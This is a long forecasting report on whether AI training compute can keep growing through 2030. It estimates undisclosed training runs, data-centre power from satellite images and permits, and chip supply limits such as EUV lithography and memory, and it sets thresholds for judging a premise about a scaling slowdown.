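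In September 2026, Epoch still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, so the public record had not grown for over a year. On the 5x trend, it should have reached about 3 × 10²⁷ by then. Developers have probably completed larger runs without publishing their size, so outsiders have to estimate it.

### Estimating a run that nobody has disclosed

The estimate multiplies four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × duration in seconds.

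Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. We can check a plausible value against the Llama 3.1 run, which used 16,000 H100s for 72 days. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, those chips could have performed at most 10²⁶ FLOP. The run took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so utilisation was about 40%.

Epoch AI estimates the full capacity of Colossus 2, a data centre belonging to Grok's maker, SpaceXAI, at 1.1 million H100-equivalents. At 35% utilisation for 100 days, it would perform about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, six or seven times the compute used to train Grok 4. Epoch expects a site with 3.7 million H100-equivalents in early 2028, and on the same assumptions that site would perform about 10²⁸ FLOP.

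Both estimates assume 16-bit numbers, and switching to 8-bit numbers could double them. An H100 processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast, so an 8-bit run at Colossus 2 would reach nearly 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch uses 8-bit speed to count H100-equivalents, so its counts would overstate the 16-bit performance of a chip that is unusually good at 8-bit arithmetic. If many developers switched in the same year, FLOP would grow rapidly, but they could make the switch only once. Lohn and Musser warned that cutting precision further eventually harms the model.

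The length of the training run matters even more. Sixty days at Colossus 2 would give 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and nine months would give about 9 × 10²⁷. Nine months with 8-bit numbers would give nearly 2 × 10²⁸, so outsiders who know a site's exact chip count could still disagree by a factor of nine about the compute used.

Training across linked sites raises the maximum further. Epoch's data-centre list includes OpenAI as a user of two Microsoft sites, in Atlanta and Wisconsin, and of Stargate Abilene in Texas. Together these sites should have about 2.2 million H100-equivalents by November 2026, twice as many as Colossus 2, though OpenAI shares the first two with Microsoft. Google has said it trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres, and Epoch calculated in its 2024 study that connections between sites could support runs of at least 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. But developers still rarely link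 whole campuses and have so far demonstrated it only below the frontier.

The same formula implies that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 66 million H100-equivalents running for 100 days at 16-bit precision and 35% utilisation. An 8-bit run of 200 days would need about 17 million, close to Epoch's figure of almost 20 million. Even that is between four and five times the size of the largest site expected in early 2028.

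### The largest single data centre

Satellite images and building permits make data centres much harder to hide than training runs. Epoch AI uses these and company statements to estimate each site's power supply, then converts power into computing capacity based on the chips the owner usually buys. For a few sites, including Colossus 2, the owner disclosed the chips. Epoch thinks its capacity estimate for a record-holding site has an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.3 of the true value, and its estimated opening date has the same chance of being within three months.

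The record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3x a year:

| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (SpaceXAI) | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 300,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 760,000 |
| July 2026 (projected) | Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1.1 million |
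| October 2027 (projected) | Goodnight (Google) | 2.0 million |
| November 2027 (projected) | QTS Cedar Rapids | 3.5 million |
| January 2028 (projected) | Hyperion (Meta) | 3.7 million |

The growth rate is uncertain because it comes from about ten observations at only five sites. When Epoch randomly shifted the dates and sizes within their margins of error and refitted the line 1,000 times, most results fell between 2.3x and 5.1x a year.

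Colossus 2 seems to have arrived roughly when Epoch expected. In September 2026, Epoch ranked it first by power capacity among operating AI data centres. Its capacity of 1.1 million H100-equivalents is slightly above the fitted line, which gives about 900,000 for July 2026.

After that, Epoch expects no meaningfully larger site until the second half of 2027. By September of that year, the line would be close to 4 million, more than three times the size of Colossus 2. This gap is poor evidence of the predicted slowdown, because the bigger sites are already under construction and the pause comes from their opening dates. Developers can also keep enlarging their runs during the gap by linking sites or training for longer. Many people will probably still take the gap as the first sign of the slowdown, but it may be more useful as a natural experiment on the effects of compute.

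The informative result will come in early 2028. Epoch describes the completion of Cedar Rapids and Hyperion as a return to trend, but Hyperion would still be about 30% below the trend line, which reaches roughly 5 million by then. Epoch also says future sites are more likely to open late than early. If both sites were a year late and Goodnight opened on time, the record would have grown from 1.1 million to at most 2 million in two and a half years, or about 1.3x a year. That would be real evidence of trouble with construction, but it wouldn't show which input had run short.

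A single site with 3.7 million H100-equivalents in early 2028 would have to grow about 2.6x a year to support a 100-day training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP at 16-bit precision at the end of 2030. At 8-bit precision, growth of about 2.1x a year would be enough.

### Why the largest run can mislead

The biggest problem is that the leading laboratories have mostly stopped publishing the size of their models and datasets, which anyone could use to calculate the training compute. Epoch's database covers only publicly known models, and a model may become public many months after its training. Missing runs are therefore always part of the reason when the latest figures seem to flatten.

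Outsiders can at least set an upper bound on the size of a training run, because no single run can use more compute than its developer has in total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total compute that five leading developers use for research, training and serving users. For companies that publish their accounts, Epoch AI also compares spending on research compute with the estimated cost of the final training runs. It matches the spending to models released a quarter later, because companies pay for the compute several months before a release.

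The meaning of "training run" has also become less clear. When pretraining took nearly all the compute, a run had an obvious beginning and end, but a developer can now keep applying reinforcement learning to the same base model for a year or more. Epoch counts a base model and its later training as one model, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a single entry. Under that rule, three successive products built on one base model could together count as a record run even if none of them used an unusually large amount of compute.

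In reinforcement learning, the model also generates much of its own training data, so forecasters have to decide whether to count the compute used to generate it. DeepMind used roughly 100 times as much compute to simulate games for AlphaGo Zero, its Go-playing system, as to train the network, according to the 2024 Epoch study. Lohn and Musser excluded the compute used to generate data. A forecaster who compares a figure that excludes this compute with one that includes it could mistake a change in accounting for hundredfold growth.

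Finally, the largest run may not produce the best model. OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4, despite its enormous pretraining run, wasn't judged markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some people suspect it lacked algorithmic improvements other laboratories had found. Those laboratories were spending heavily on experiments to choose a training recipe. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explained that these experiments have to come before the expensive run.

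If developers chose smaller runs because experiments were a better use of their chips, then a flat record for the largest run doesn't help test the scaling-window argument. It doesn't show whether scaling has reached a limit, and total compute could still be growing 3x a year. But experiments only justify the compute they use if the developer eventually applies the results at scale, so several years without larger runs would be hard to explain as preparation.

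### Thresholds for the end of 2028 and of 2030

The thresholds below assume that Epoch or someone else can estimate the size of the largest training run to within a factor of about three. Most of the 2028 boundaries are geometric midpoints between the growth paths above.

| Date | Largest run (FLOP) | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2028 | Below 7 × 10²⁷ | Growth slowed before the predicted limits should have bound, which points to weak demand or a change of method |
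| End of 2028 | 7 × 10²⁷ to 6 × 10²⁸ | Growth near 3x a year, as the 2030 projection requires |
| End of 2028 | Above 6 × 10²⁸ | Growth nearer 5x a year; limits have not yet had much effect |
| End of 2030 | Below 3 × 10²⁸ | A stall, and a clear miss for Epoch's projection |
| End of 2030 | 3 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | The level alone does not settle premise 2 |
| End of 2030 | Above 2 × 10³⁰ | More than Epoch's whole range for power allowed, and strong evidence against premise 2 |

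A result in the lowest band for 2028 would be a problem for the scaling-window argument, even though it would look like a slowdown. One site due at the start of that year could perform 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days. If the largest run were still smaller than that, developers would have had the chips for a larger run but chosen to use them for something else. The 3 × 10²⁸ boundary for 2030 is based on similar reasoning. The same site could perform that much computation in about four and a half months using 8-bit numbers, so a lower figure would mean the largest runs had hardly grown in nearly three years.

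The middle band for 2030 is wide because the level depends so much on what happened before 2029. Growth from the end of 2028 to the end of 2030 is a more useful measure. Over that period, runs would grow ninefold at 3x a year and a little over twofold at 1.5x a year, so 4.5-fold growth is a natural dividing line. The gradual taper described earlier would give about fivefold growth, which is too close to the line to classify.

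Growth above ninefold should count only modestly against premise 2, since run sizes can lag behind chip supply by a year or two. Growth below 4.5-fold should count in favor of the premise only if power or chips were also scarce, because developers might simply have preferred smaller runs.

A forecaster should record now which estimate she will use. Epoch's published figures from mid-2029 and mid-2031 would leave time for late disclosures. As a fallback, she could apply the formula to the largest operating site on each date, always assuming 16-bit numbers, 35% utilisation and 100 days. The result may be several times too high or too low, but keeping the assumptions fixed prevents a change of number format or a longer run from being mistaken for new hardware. If the two estimates fall in opposite outer bands, she should record the result as undecided.

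## Checking data-centre power commitments against what is switched on

In 2024, Epoch AI expected power to limit training runs before chips did. Power is also easier to check than the size of a run, but companies announce far more power than they switch on, so anyone testing premise 2 has to decide how much of each announcement to count.

### What the projections for 2030 measure

Power figures may refer to IT power, which is what the chips, servers and network equipment can draw, or to facility power, which also covers cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that facility power is 1.2 times IT power for cloud giants such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 times for most others. The Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle was the largest in November 2026, with about 1,037 MW of IT power according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).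 Multiplying by 1.2 gives a facility power of about 1.24 GW.

In its 2024 study, Epoch estimated that by 2030 suppliers could deliver 1–5 GW to a single training run at one site, or 2–45 GW to a run spread across several. New Carlisle has already passed 1 GW, the low end of the single-site range.

Other projections extend trends in demand. Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, divided the expected growth in training compute by the expected gains in chip efficiency and run length. They concluded that the largest training run of 2030 would draw 4–16 GW, but did not model whether anyone could supply that much. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the power needs of the leading systems had grown 2.0x a year since 2019, and extended that trend from the 300 MW of xAI's Colossus in March 2025.

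| Projection | What it measures | Figure for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Power available to a run at one site | 1–5 GW |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Power available to a run across several sites | 2–45 GW |
| Epoch AI and EPRI | Power the largest run would draw | 4–16 GW |
| Pilz and colleagues | Peak facility power of the leading system, on one campus, in June | 9 GW |
| Epoch AI and EPRI | All AI data centres | Over 100 GW worldwide, over 50 GW in the US |

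Pilz and colleagues expected a single 9 GW campus to face severe trouble with permits and equipment, and thought developers would spread their training runs across several sites instead.

The growth this projection needs is slower than the recent trend. Colossus 2 had about 946 MW of IT power in September 2026, and June 2030 is 3.75 years later, so the required rate is

(9,000 / 946)^(1/3.75) ≈ 1.8x a year.

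The ratio falls to about 1.7x when both figures are for facility power, because Colossus 2 needs roughly 1.3 GW once cooling is included. Epoch AI finds that the record for power at a single site has grown 2.3x a year since mid-2024. The largest site is also well ahead of the projection by Pilz and colleagues, in which the leading system would need only 600 MW by June 2026.

The sites now under construction suggest slower growth from 2028. Expansions at New Carlisle and Colossus 2 stay roughly on trend into early 2027, but the three records due in 2028 are at about half the trend level. A separate line that Epoch fitted to the planned sites rises only 1.5x a year. Epoch calls this weak evidence at most, because the past trend is based on six records and the planned dates may change. Epoch also lists a site only once construction has begun, and xAI planned to build Colossus 2 to 1 GW in 12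 months, so a site that will set a record in late 2028 might not be on the list yet.

### How much power continued growth would take

Premise 2 concerns all AI compute, so the world total matters more than the largest site. Epoch AI tracks 99 sites with 20.4 GW of facility power in total, and estimates that its database covers 45% of the world's AI computing capacity (90% range: 30–78%). If the missing sites use about as much power per unit of compute, the world total is about 45 GW, with a range of 26–68 GW. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* also gives a figure in the tens of gigawatts for AI's worldwide power draw.

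Compute can grow faster than power because chips become more efficient. The record for computing capacity at one site has grown 3.3x a year and the record for power 2.3x, so compute per watt has grown about 1.4x a year. Epoch and EPRI report the same 40% annual efficiency gain for leading chips. At that rate, total compute growth of 3x a year requires power to grow about 2.1x a year, while Todd's slower rate of 1.5x requires only about 1.1x.

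If AI power is 45 GW at the end of 2026 and grows 2.1x a year, it would reach about 200 GW at the end of 2028 and roughly 900 GW at the end of 2030. Epoch and EPRI say that 50 GW would approach 5% of US generating capacity, so 900 GW would be most of that capacity. If AI power starts at 26 GW instead, it would still exceed 500 GW at the end of 2030.

This calculation supports premise 2 better than any delayed project does. Even if efficiency improved 1.6x a year instead of 1.4x, the world would still need over 500 GW by 2030. To keep compute growing 3x a year on just 100 GW, efficiency would have to improve about 2.5x a year. Suppliers may well exceed the projected "over 100 GW", but they probably won't provide five times as much.

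The slowdown could begin before Todd expects. Tripling compute in both 2027 and 2028 would mean adding about 160 GW in two years, more than three times the power AI uses now.

### From announcement to working chips

Announced data-centre power capacity has to pass through several stages before it runs any AI. A forecaster can classify each project by the latest stage for which she has evidence.

| Stage | Evidence | What can still go wrong |
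|---|---|---|
| Announced | Press release or investment pledge | The developer never builds it, or builds less |
| Permitted | Air-quality and building permits, tax agreements | Plans shrink or change |
| Power secured | Signed grid connection, or generators bought for the site | Equipment arrives late |
| Under construction | Cleared land, then roofs | The site opens months late |
| Energised | Working substation and cooling | Chips have not arrived |
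| Filled with chips | Company disclosure, chip deliveries | The owner runs it below capacity |

For the first stage, Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) provides a rough estimate of how far to discount planned power. It predicts that developers will build half of all proposed data centres over 100 MW and that half of those built will reach their planned power, which would bring 25% of the planned power into use. This figure leaves out the power used by sites that open but don't reach their planned level. If those sites reached half their planned power on average, the total would be about 37.5%.

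OpenAI's Stargate programme with Oracle and SoftBank shows how far planned capacity can exceed what is switched on. Quartz (2026) reported that the programme had about 7 GW of planned capacity against a target of 10 GW. Its largest operating site, at Abilene in Texas, had 824 MW of IT power in November 2026.

Requests to connect to the grid belong with announcements, because a developer looking for the quickest connection can apply in several places for a single data centre. The total in a grid operator's queue therefore counts some demand more than once. Only a signed agreement moves a project to the third stage. A pause in approvals, such as the one in Texas in August 2026, mainly affects projects without a signed agreement, so it may take a year or more to reduce operating capacity.

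Construction is the most informative stage for a forecast one or two years ahead. Sightline Climate, an analyst firm cited by TechSpot, counted at least 16 GW across 140 US projects due in 2026, but only about 5 GW was under construction. The large sites Epoch tracks take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW. Smaller sites can be quicker, but much of the 11 GW not yet under construction was probably never going to open on time. Sightline expected 30–50% of the year's projects to be late or cancelled.

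Data-centre projects have so far been delayed more often than cancelled. According to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), more than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 ran late, while Sightline's database listed only nine cancellations. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports that satellite analysis by another firm, SynMax, found about 40% of sites due in 2026 at risk of delays longer than three months. The companies involved deny being behind schedule.

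Delays don't necessarily slow growth in capacity. If every site opens six months late, capacity reaches each level six months later but grows at the same rate. Growth slows only if delays get longer or developers abandon more projects, so the average delay matters less than whether it is increasing.

### Reading megawatts from satellite images

Epoch begins with free, low-resolution images, which it uses to date the clearing of land and the completion of roofs. It then buys sharper ones, at 30 cm per pixel or better, and counts the cooling units and their fans. From manufacturers' specifications, it estimates how much heat each unit can remove:

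IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead.

The overhead term accounts for the heat that lights and power supplies also give off. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch saw seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling. The water flow in the permit implied almost exactly the same figure.

Permits are more useful for future plans. Data centres usually need an air-quality permit for their diesel backup generators, and the number and size of the generators indicate how much power the owner expects to use. Permits are less informative at the largest sites, where owners increasingly install much less backup than the site's peak demand. Company statements give a third estimate. For Abilene, Epoch compared six estimates of facility power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and chose 147 MW.

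The method can fail badly when an analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch at first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Some Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside. Epoch expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and 80% of its opening dates to be within six months of the actual date.

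Images also can't show whether the racks are full. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) describes two buildings at Abilene as "likely fully operational" in the caption to an image from 26 September 2025. Epoch's later data give the site 105 MW of IT power on that date, about one building's worth, and show that it did not reach 211 MW until late December. A forecaster should therefore expect estimates for even the recent past to change between editions, and save a copy of the data she uses.

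The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends imagery as an independent check on permits and company claims. But its author worked on Epoch's project, so its agreement with Epoch adds little evidence.

### How the forecasts of November 2025 turned out

In November 2025, Epoch forecast when five sites would reach 1 GW of facility power. Its later estimates of IT power, multiplied by 1.2 or 1.4 to estimate facility power, show roughly when they did.

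| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Reached 1 GW | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | January 2026 | March 2026 | 2 months |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | February 2026 | June 2026 | 4 months |
| Fayetteville, or Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | March 2026, borderline | Not reached; 0.8–0.9 GW since June | – |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | Between October 2026 and January 2027, as projected in September | 5–8 months |
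| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | July 2026 | About November 2026 | 4 months |

Each delay is small enough that errors in dating or measurement could explain most of it, but errors alone would be unlikely to make all five sites late. For sites already well into construction, it seems reasonable to add about four months to the expected date, which is little compared with the years of growth at stake in premise 2. But all five forecasts were made less than a year ahead, and longer ones will probably miss by more.

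Epoch expected the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin in March 2026 and the whole site by September 2027. The first phase, with 369 MW of IT power, arrived in April, a month late. The date for the full site has moved back about eight months, to the second quarter of 2028, with more than a year of construction left. The planned size seems to have changed little. In 2025, Epoch expected the site to cost upwards of $100 billion, at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, which implies at least 2.3 GW. It now projects 2.263 GW.

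Epoch still expects the first phase of Meta's Hyperion, in Louisiana, in January 2028, now with about 1.7 GW of IT power. That date is still in the future, so it doesn't yet show whether Meta can deliver on time. Epoch also expects OpenAI's Stargate site in New Mexico to reach 1.75 GW in 2028. If that site, Hyperion, the full Fairwater campus and New Carlisle's 2028 expansion are all delayed past the end of 2028, the largest site will have grown only from about 1.0 GW to 1.5 GW in two years.

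### OpenAI's forecast for 2027

OpenAI has published the total power of the data centres it uses: 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, which is growth of about 3x a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the company's internal forecast for 2027 is "low double-digit" gigawatts. If that means 12 GW at the end of 2027, its power would have to grow about 2.5x a year from the end of 2025. Some outside analysts expect 5–6 GW by the end of 2026, in which case it would have to grow 2–2.4x in 2027 to reach 12 GW.

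OpenAI should have about 4.2 GW of IT power by the end of July 2027 at the sites where Epoch's database lists it as a user, even if it gets all the capacity at those it shares with Microsoft. The forecast therefore depends heavily on sites missing from the database, which covers less than half of the world's capacity, and on a rush of openings in the last five months of 2027.

If OpenAI meets the forecast, that would be weak evidence about premise 2. OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, so it can grow for a while by renting a larger share of what others build. A miss would be more informative, provided that OpenAI still wanted the power and could pay for it.

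### Whether money can buy the power

Todd responds to worries about electricity by saying that AI companies can afford to outbid other users, and the costs support this. Epoch estimates that each gigawatt of IT power takes $38 billion of capital, $26 billion of it for servers and networks and the rest for construction. Spread over five years for the servers and networks and fifteen for the buildings, that is about $6 billion a year. If a site with a gigawatt of IT power has 1.3 GW of facility power, draws 70% of that on average and pays $70 per megawatt-hour, its electricity would cost less than $0.6 billion a year, under a tenth of the total. Tripling the electricity price would raise the total by only about 17%.

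A developer with that much to spend can also build its own power station. Abilene has gas turbines on site, and Epoch notes that some data centres generate their own power so they can open sooner, though almost all connect to the grid eventually.

The reply is convincing for any single company, but less so for the industry. TechSpot reports that the main causes of delay are difficulty obtaining electrical equipment and securing enough power. An AI company that pays more for a transformer may take it from another AI company, which leaves total compute unchanged until manufacturers expand. High prices will encourage them to expand, but new factories take time to build. A higher bid also wouldn't get around a ban on construction. In February 2026, Axios reported that Sightline had counted more than ten new moratorium proposals in US states within a month.

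So power is more likely to slow growth for some years than to stop it at a fixed level. That may be enough for the scaling-window argument, because premise 4 requires only a period of slower growth.

### Thresholds for 2027 to 2030

The world total is the best test of premise 2, but Epoch's database doesn't give it directly. The database grew from 86 sites to 99 in the autumn of 2026, partly because Epoch found more of them. Dividing the tracked power by Epoch's estimate of the database's coverage roughly corrects for this. Growth over two years is also a safer measure than the level, since the starting figure could be off by half.

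| Measure | Date or period | Low | Undecided | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's total capacity | End of 2027 | Below 6 GW | 6–10 GW | Above 10 GW |
| Largest site, IT power | End of 2028 | Below 1.5 GW | 1.5–3 GW | Above 3 GW |
| World AI power, growth | End of 2026 to end of 2028 | Below 2-fold | 2- to 3.5-fold | Above 3.5-fold |
| Largest site, facility power | June 2030 | Below 4 GW | 4–9 GW | Above 9 GW |
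| World AI power, growth | End of 2028 to end of 2030 | Below 1.5-fold | 1.5- to 3.5-fold | Above 3.5-fold |

With efficiency improving 1.4x a year, 3.5-fold growth in power over two years means that compute grows about 2.6x a year. Growth that fast between 2028 and 2030 would be strong evidence against premise 2. If power grew less than 1.5-fold in the same period, compute would grow less than about 1.7x a year, close to what Todd predicts. The gradual taper would need power to grow about 2.7-fold, so it falls in the undecided column, as it did for training runs.

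A low value before the end of 2028 would mean growth had slowed earlier than Todd expects. It would be evidence of a power limit only if developers were still waiting for connections and equipment. If finished sites stood half empty, the cause would be weak demand or a shortage of chips.

The size of the largest site should count for less than the world total. Developers can link campuses, so the record for a single site could stay flat from 2028 while total compute keeps growing.

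## Counting AI chips and the share the leading labs use

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in early 2026, Dylan Patel, who runs the chip-analysis firm SemiAnalysis, said he expected chips to replace power as the main limit on AI because chip factories take longer to build than data centres. He thought that by 2028 or 2029 the main limit on chip production would be the supply of ASML's lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon.

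AI chips have avoided this limit so far by taking over capacity that phones used to fill. They now use about half of TSMC's most advanced capacity, according to 80,000 Hours, so one more doubling would use up all of it. *Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025, AI Futures Project) estimated that AI chips took at most 3% of TSMC's two most advanced production lines in 2023, and projected that they would take no more than about 40% in 2027 even if their output doubled every year. The two estimates may not cover the same production lines, but the spare capacity seems to have shrunk faster than Dean expected. Patel says there is no capacity left to shift to AI chips, since Nvidia is already the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix, the biggest memory maker.

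The growth in AI computing power sold each year is therefore a product of three things:

growth in new AI compute = growth in advanced chip output × growth in AI's share of it × improvement per chip.

If AI's share rose from 50% to 80% over three years, the middle term would add about 17% a year during that time and very little afterwards.

### Where the figure of 1.5x comes from

Todd's figures for 2029 onwards are 20% more chips and 30% better chips each year, which multiply to 1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56, or roughly 1.5x a year. They leave out changes in the share of chips the leading labs use.

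The 20% comes partly from Patel, whose figures show how it might be derived. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML makes. Patel estimated that 250–300 were in use and that ASML could build about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and slightly over 100 a year by 2030. The world's stock of machines would then grow about 25% in 2026 but only 17% in 2030, when it would reach about 700.

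More money wouldn't quickly change this. Patel calculates that the chips for one gigawatt of data centre need about 2 million EUV exposures, each covering a whole silicon wafer. One EUV machine makes about 75 exposures an hour and runs 90% of the time, so a gigawatt a year takes about three and a half machines. Those machines cost $1.2 billion together, while the data centre costs about $50 billion. AI companies could easily pay several times the price, but every machine needs about 18 extremely precise mirrors, and Patel guesses that the optics company Zeiss has fewer than a thousand people making them.

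Patel also thinks ASML and its suppliers could have expanded faster but didn't believe the demand forecasts. That may be changing. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that ASML planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028. If this applies to EUV machines, ASML could build almost 120 in 2028, more than Patel expected by 2030. If it kept expanding by 30% a year, the stock of machines would grow about 28% a year.

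ASML has missed such a target before. It once aimed to be able to build 90 EUV machines a year by 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030*, but Patel's figure for 2026 is only 70. SemiAnalysis doubted at the time that there would be enough demand for 90. Demand is no longer the problem, so this miss is only a rough guide to whether ASML will meet the new targets.

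The 30% improvement per chip is easier to defend if it means computing power per unit of silicon. Dean expected Nvidia's Rubin chip, three years after the H100, to have six times the H100's computing power but 2.4 times its silicon area. That is a gain of 2.5x per unit of area, or about 1.35x a year.

Todd uses a higher figure to explain today's growth of 3x a year. In a note, he attributes that growth to a doubling of spending on chips and a 1.6x gain in AI performance per dollar. Part of this gain comes from designing chips for AI, for example by using less precise numbers. One such change made chips about ten times faster, but designers can't repeat it indefinitely.

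| Chip output | Improvement per chip | AI's share of output | Growth in new AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| +20% a year | 1.3x | Constant | 1.6x a year |
| +28% a year | 1.3x | Constant | 1.7x a year |
| +20% a year | 1.6x | Constant | 1.9x a year |
| +28% a year | 1.6x | Rises from 50% to 80% in three years | 2.4x a year |

Every assumption in the last row favors fast chip growth, and the result is almost as high as the 2.5x that Epoch AI measures today. Todd's 1.5x is therefore near the low end of what these inputs allow. Sustained growth of 3x a year is much harder to reach. By the previous section's estimate, it would require about 460 GW of new AI capacity in 2030 alone. Patel's 700 machines could support 200 GW a year if they made nothing except AI chips, and 900 machines could support about 260 GW. He ignores improvements in the machines, but those improvements would have to be very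 large to close the gap.

### Packaging, memory and older factories

Shortages other than lithography may also limit chip production. In 2025, Dean expected advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory attached to AI chips) to limit growth in chip output to about 1.65x a year through 2027. He assumed that production lines for both would double every year, but that output would grow more slowly because the products would become harder to make. From 2028, he expected a shortage of silicon wafers to reduce output growth to about 1.25x a year, close to Todd's figure.

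TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in October 2026 that the company was expanding packaging capacity substantially every year but still couldn't fully meet demand (NOWnews, *台積電法說會重點一次看！營收、獲利單季新高 德州擴廠有新進展*, 2026). But Patel considers packaging much simpler to expand than chip manufacturing, so the shortage seems more likely to delay growth by a year or so than to set its long-run rate.

Memory could hold growth back for longer because its makers compete with processor makers for the same lithography machines. A gigawatt of Rubin chips needs about 170,000 memory wafers, compared with 55,000 of the most advanced processor wafers. By May 2026, memory made up nearly two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Memory makers are responding by buying more equipment. ASML expects its equipment sales to them to rise about 75% in 2026, according to Tom's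 Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, objected that the industry keeps finding ways around the bottlenecks people name, as it did with on-site gas turbines when the grid was too slow. He suggested making AI chips in older factories that don't need EUV machines. With the same number format, Nvidia's newer chips have only about three times the raw speed of a chip made in those factories. Dylan Patel replied that this could happen if demand became extreme enough, but that raw speed understates the difference. A large model runs on many chips at once, and weaker chips spend more time passing data between them. Older factories could therefore supply lower-quality compute that would soften a shortage but not restore the old growth rate.

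### What the sales figures show

The best direct evidence is Epoch AI's estimate of the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, which is the source of the 2.5x figure. Growth was roughly 6x in 2023 because Nvidia's H100 arrived just as demand took off. Growth appears to have slowed further since 2024, but the change isn't statistically significant. Epoch suggests it may reflect a gap between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any Rubin sales in the quarter ending in July 2026.

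Quarterly figures are also erratic. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that shipments of Google's AI chips through its partner Broadcom doubled in one quarter of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. That is more than Epoch thinks OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025. Comparing calendar years avoids most of this noise, and counting every maker's chips avoids mistaking a drop in Nvidia's market share for a slowdown in supply.

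People often confuse growth in yearly sales with growth in the total number of chips. In January 2026, an Epoch AI headline said the world's AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3x a year. The October headline gave a doubling time of nine months, or 2.5x a year, but only for new capacity. These figures measure different things, so the sharp slowdown they seem to show within ten months may not be real.

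The example below starts from Epoch's estimate that buyers had acquired about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. It assumes that sales keep growing 2.5x a year through 2028 and 1.5x a year after that, and it ignores retired chips.

| Year | Sold in the year (millions) | Growth in sales | Total at year end (millions) | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
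| 2025 | 13 | – | 20 | 3.0x |
| 2026 | 33 | 2.5x | 53 | 2.7x |
| 2027 | 83 | 2.5x | 137 | 2.6x |
| 2028 | 208 | 2.5x | 345 | 2.5x |
| 2029 | 312 | 1.5x | 657 | 1.9x |
| 2030 | 469 | 1.5x | 1,126 | 1.7x |
| 2031 | 703 | 1.5x | 1,829 | 1.6x |

Growth in chip sales drops at once in 2029, but growth in total compute takes years to slow to the same rate. Todd applies his 1.5x a year to the compute available for AI, although he derives it from a calculation about new chips. In the table, total compute would grow about eightfold between the end of 2028 and the end of 2032, compared with fivefold at a steady 1.5x. Eightfold is still far below the 30-fold growth at which premise 2 would fail.

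Because of the lag, sales are a useful early sign of a slowdown in total compute growth. In the gradual taper described earlier, total compute still grows 2.1x in 2030, but sales growth would already have to fall to about 1.9x that year and 1.5x in 2031.

Counting in H100-equivalents can understate growth in what AI chips can do. Epoch found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6x, because newer chips run agents more efficiently than their arithmetic speed suggests. Patel says that Nvidia designed Rubin mainly for 4-bit and 6-bit numbers, so a count based on 8-bit speed may understate its usefulness. Slower growth in H100-equivalents would therefore matter less if developers could still run far more agents, or generate far more data for reinforcement learning, each year.

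### Forecasts for 2030 and 2031

In April 2025, Dean forecast that the world's AI compute would grow 2.25x a year, to 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. His forecast put the total at 18 million at the end of 2025, slightly below Epoch's estimate of about 20 million. If sales keep growing 2.5x a year, the total will pass 100 million several months earlier than he forecast.

The forecasts for 2030, however, have fallen. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which supports a scenario about Europe's future with AI, cites a 2025 projection by the AI Futures Project of 435 GW by 2030. An earlier Europe 2031 draft gives the Project's newer figure as 300 GW and extends it to 373 GW in 2031. In these projections, yearly growth falls from about 2.2x now to 1.25x by 2031.

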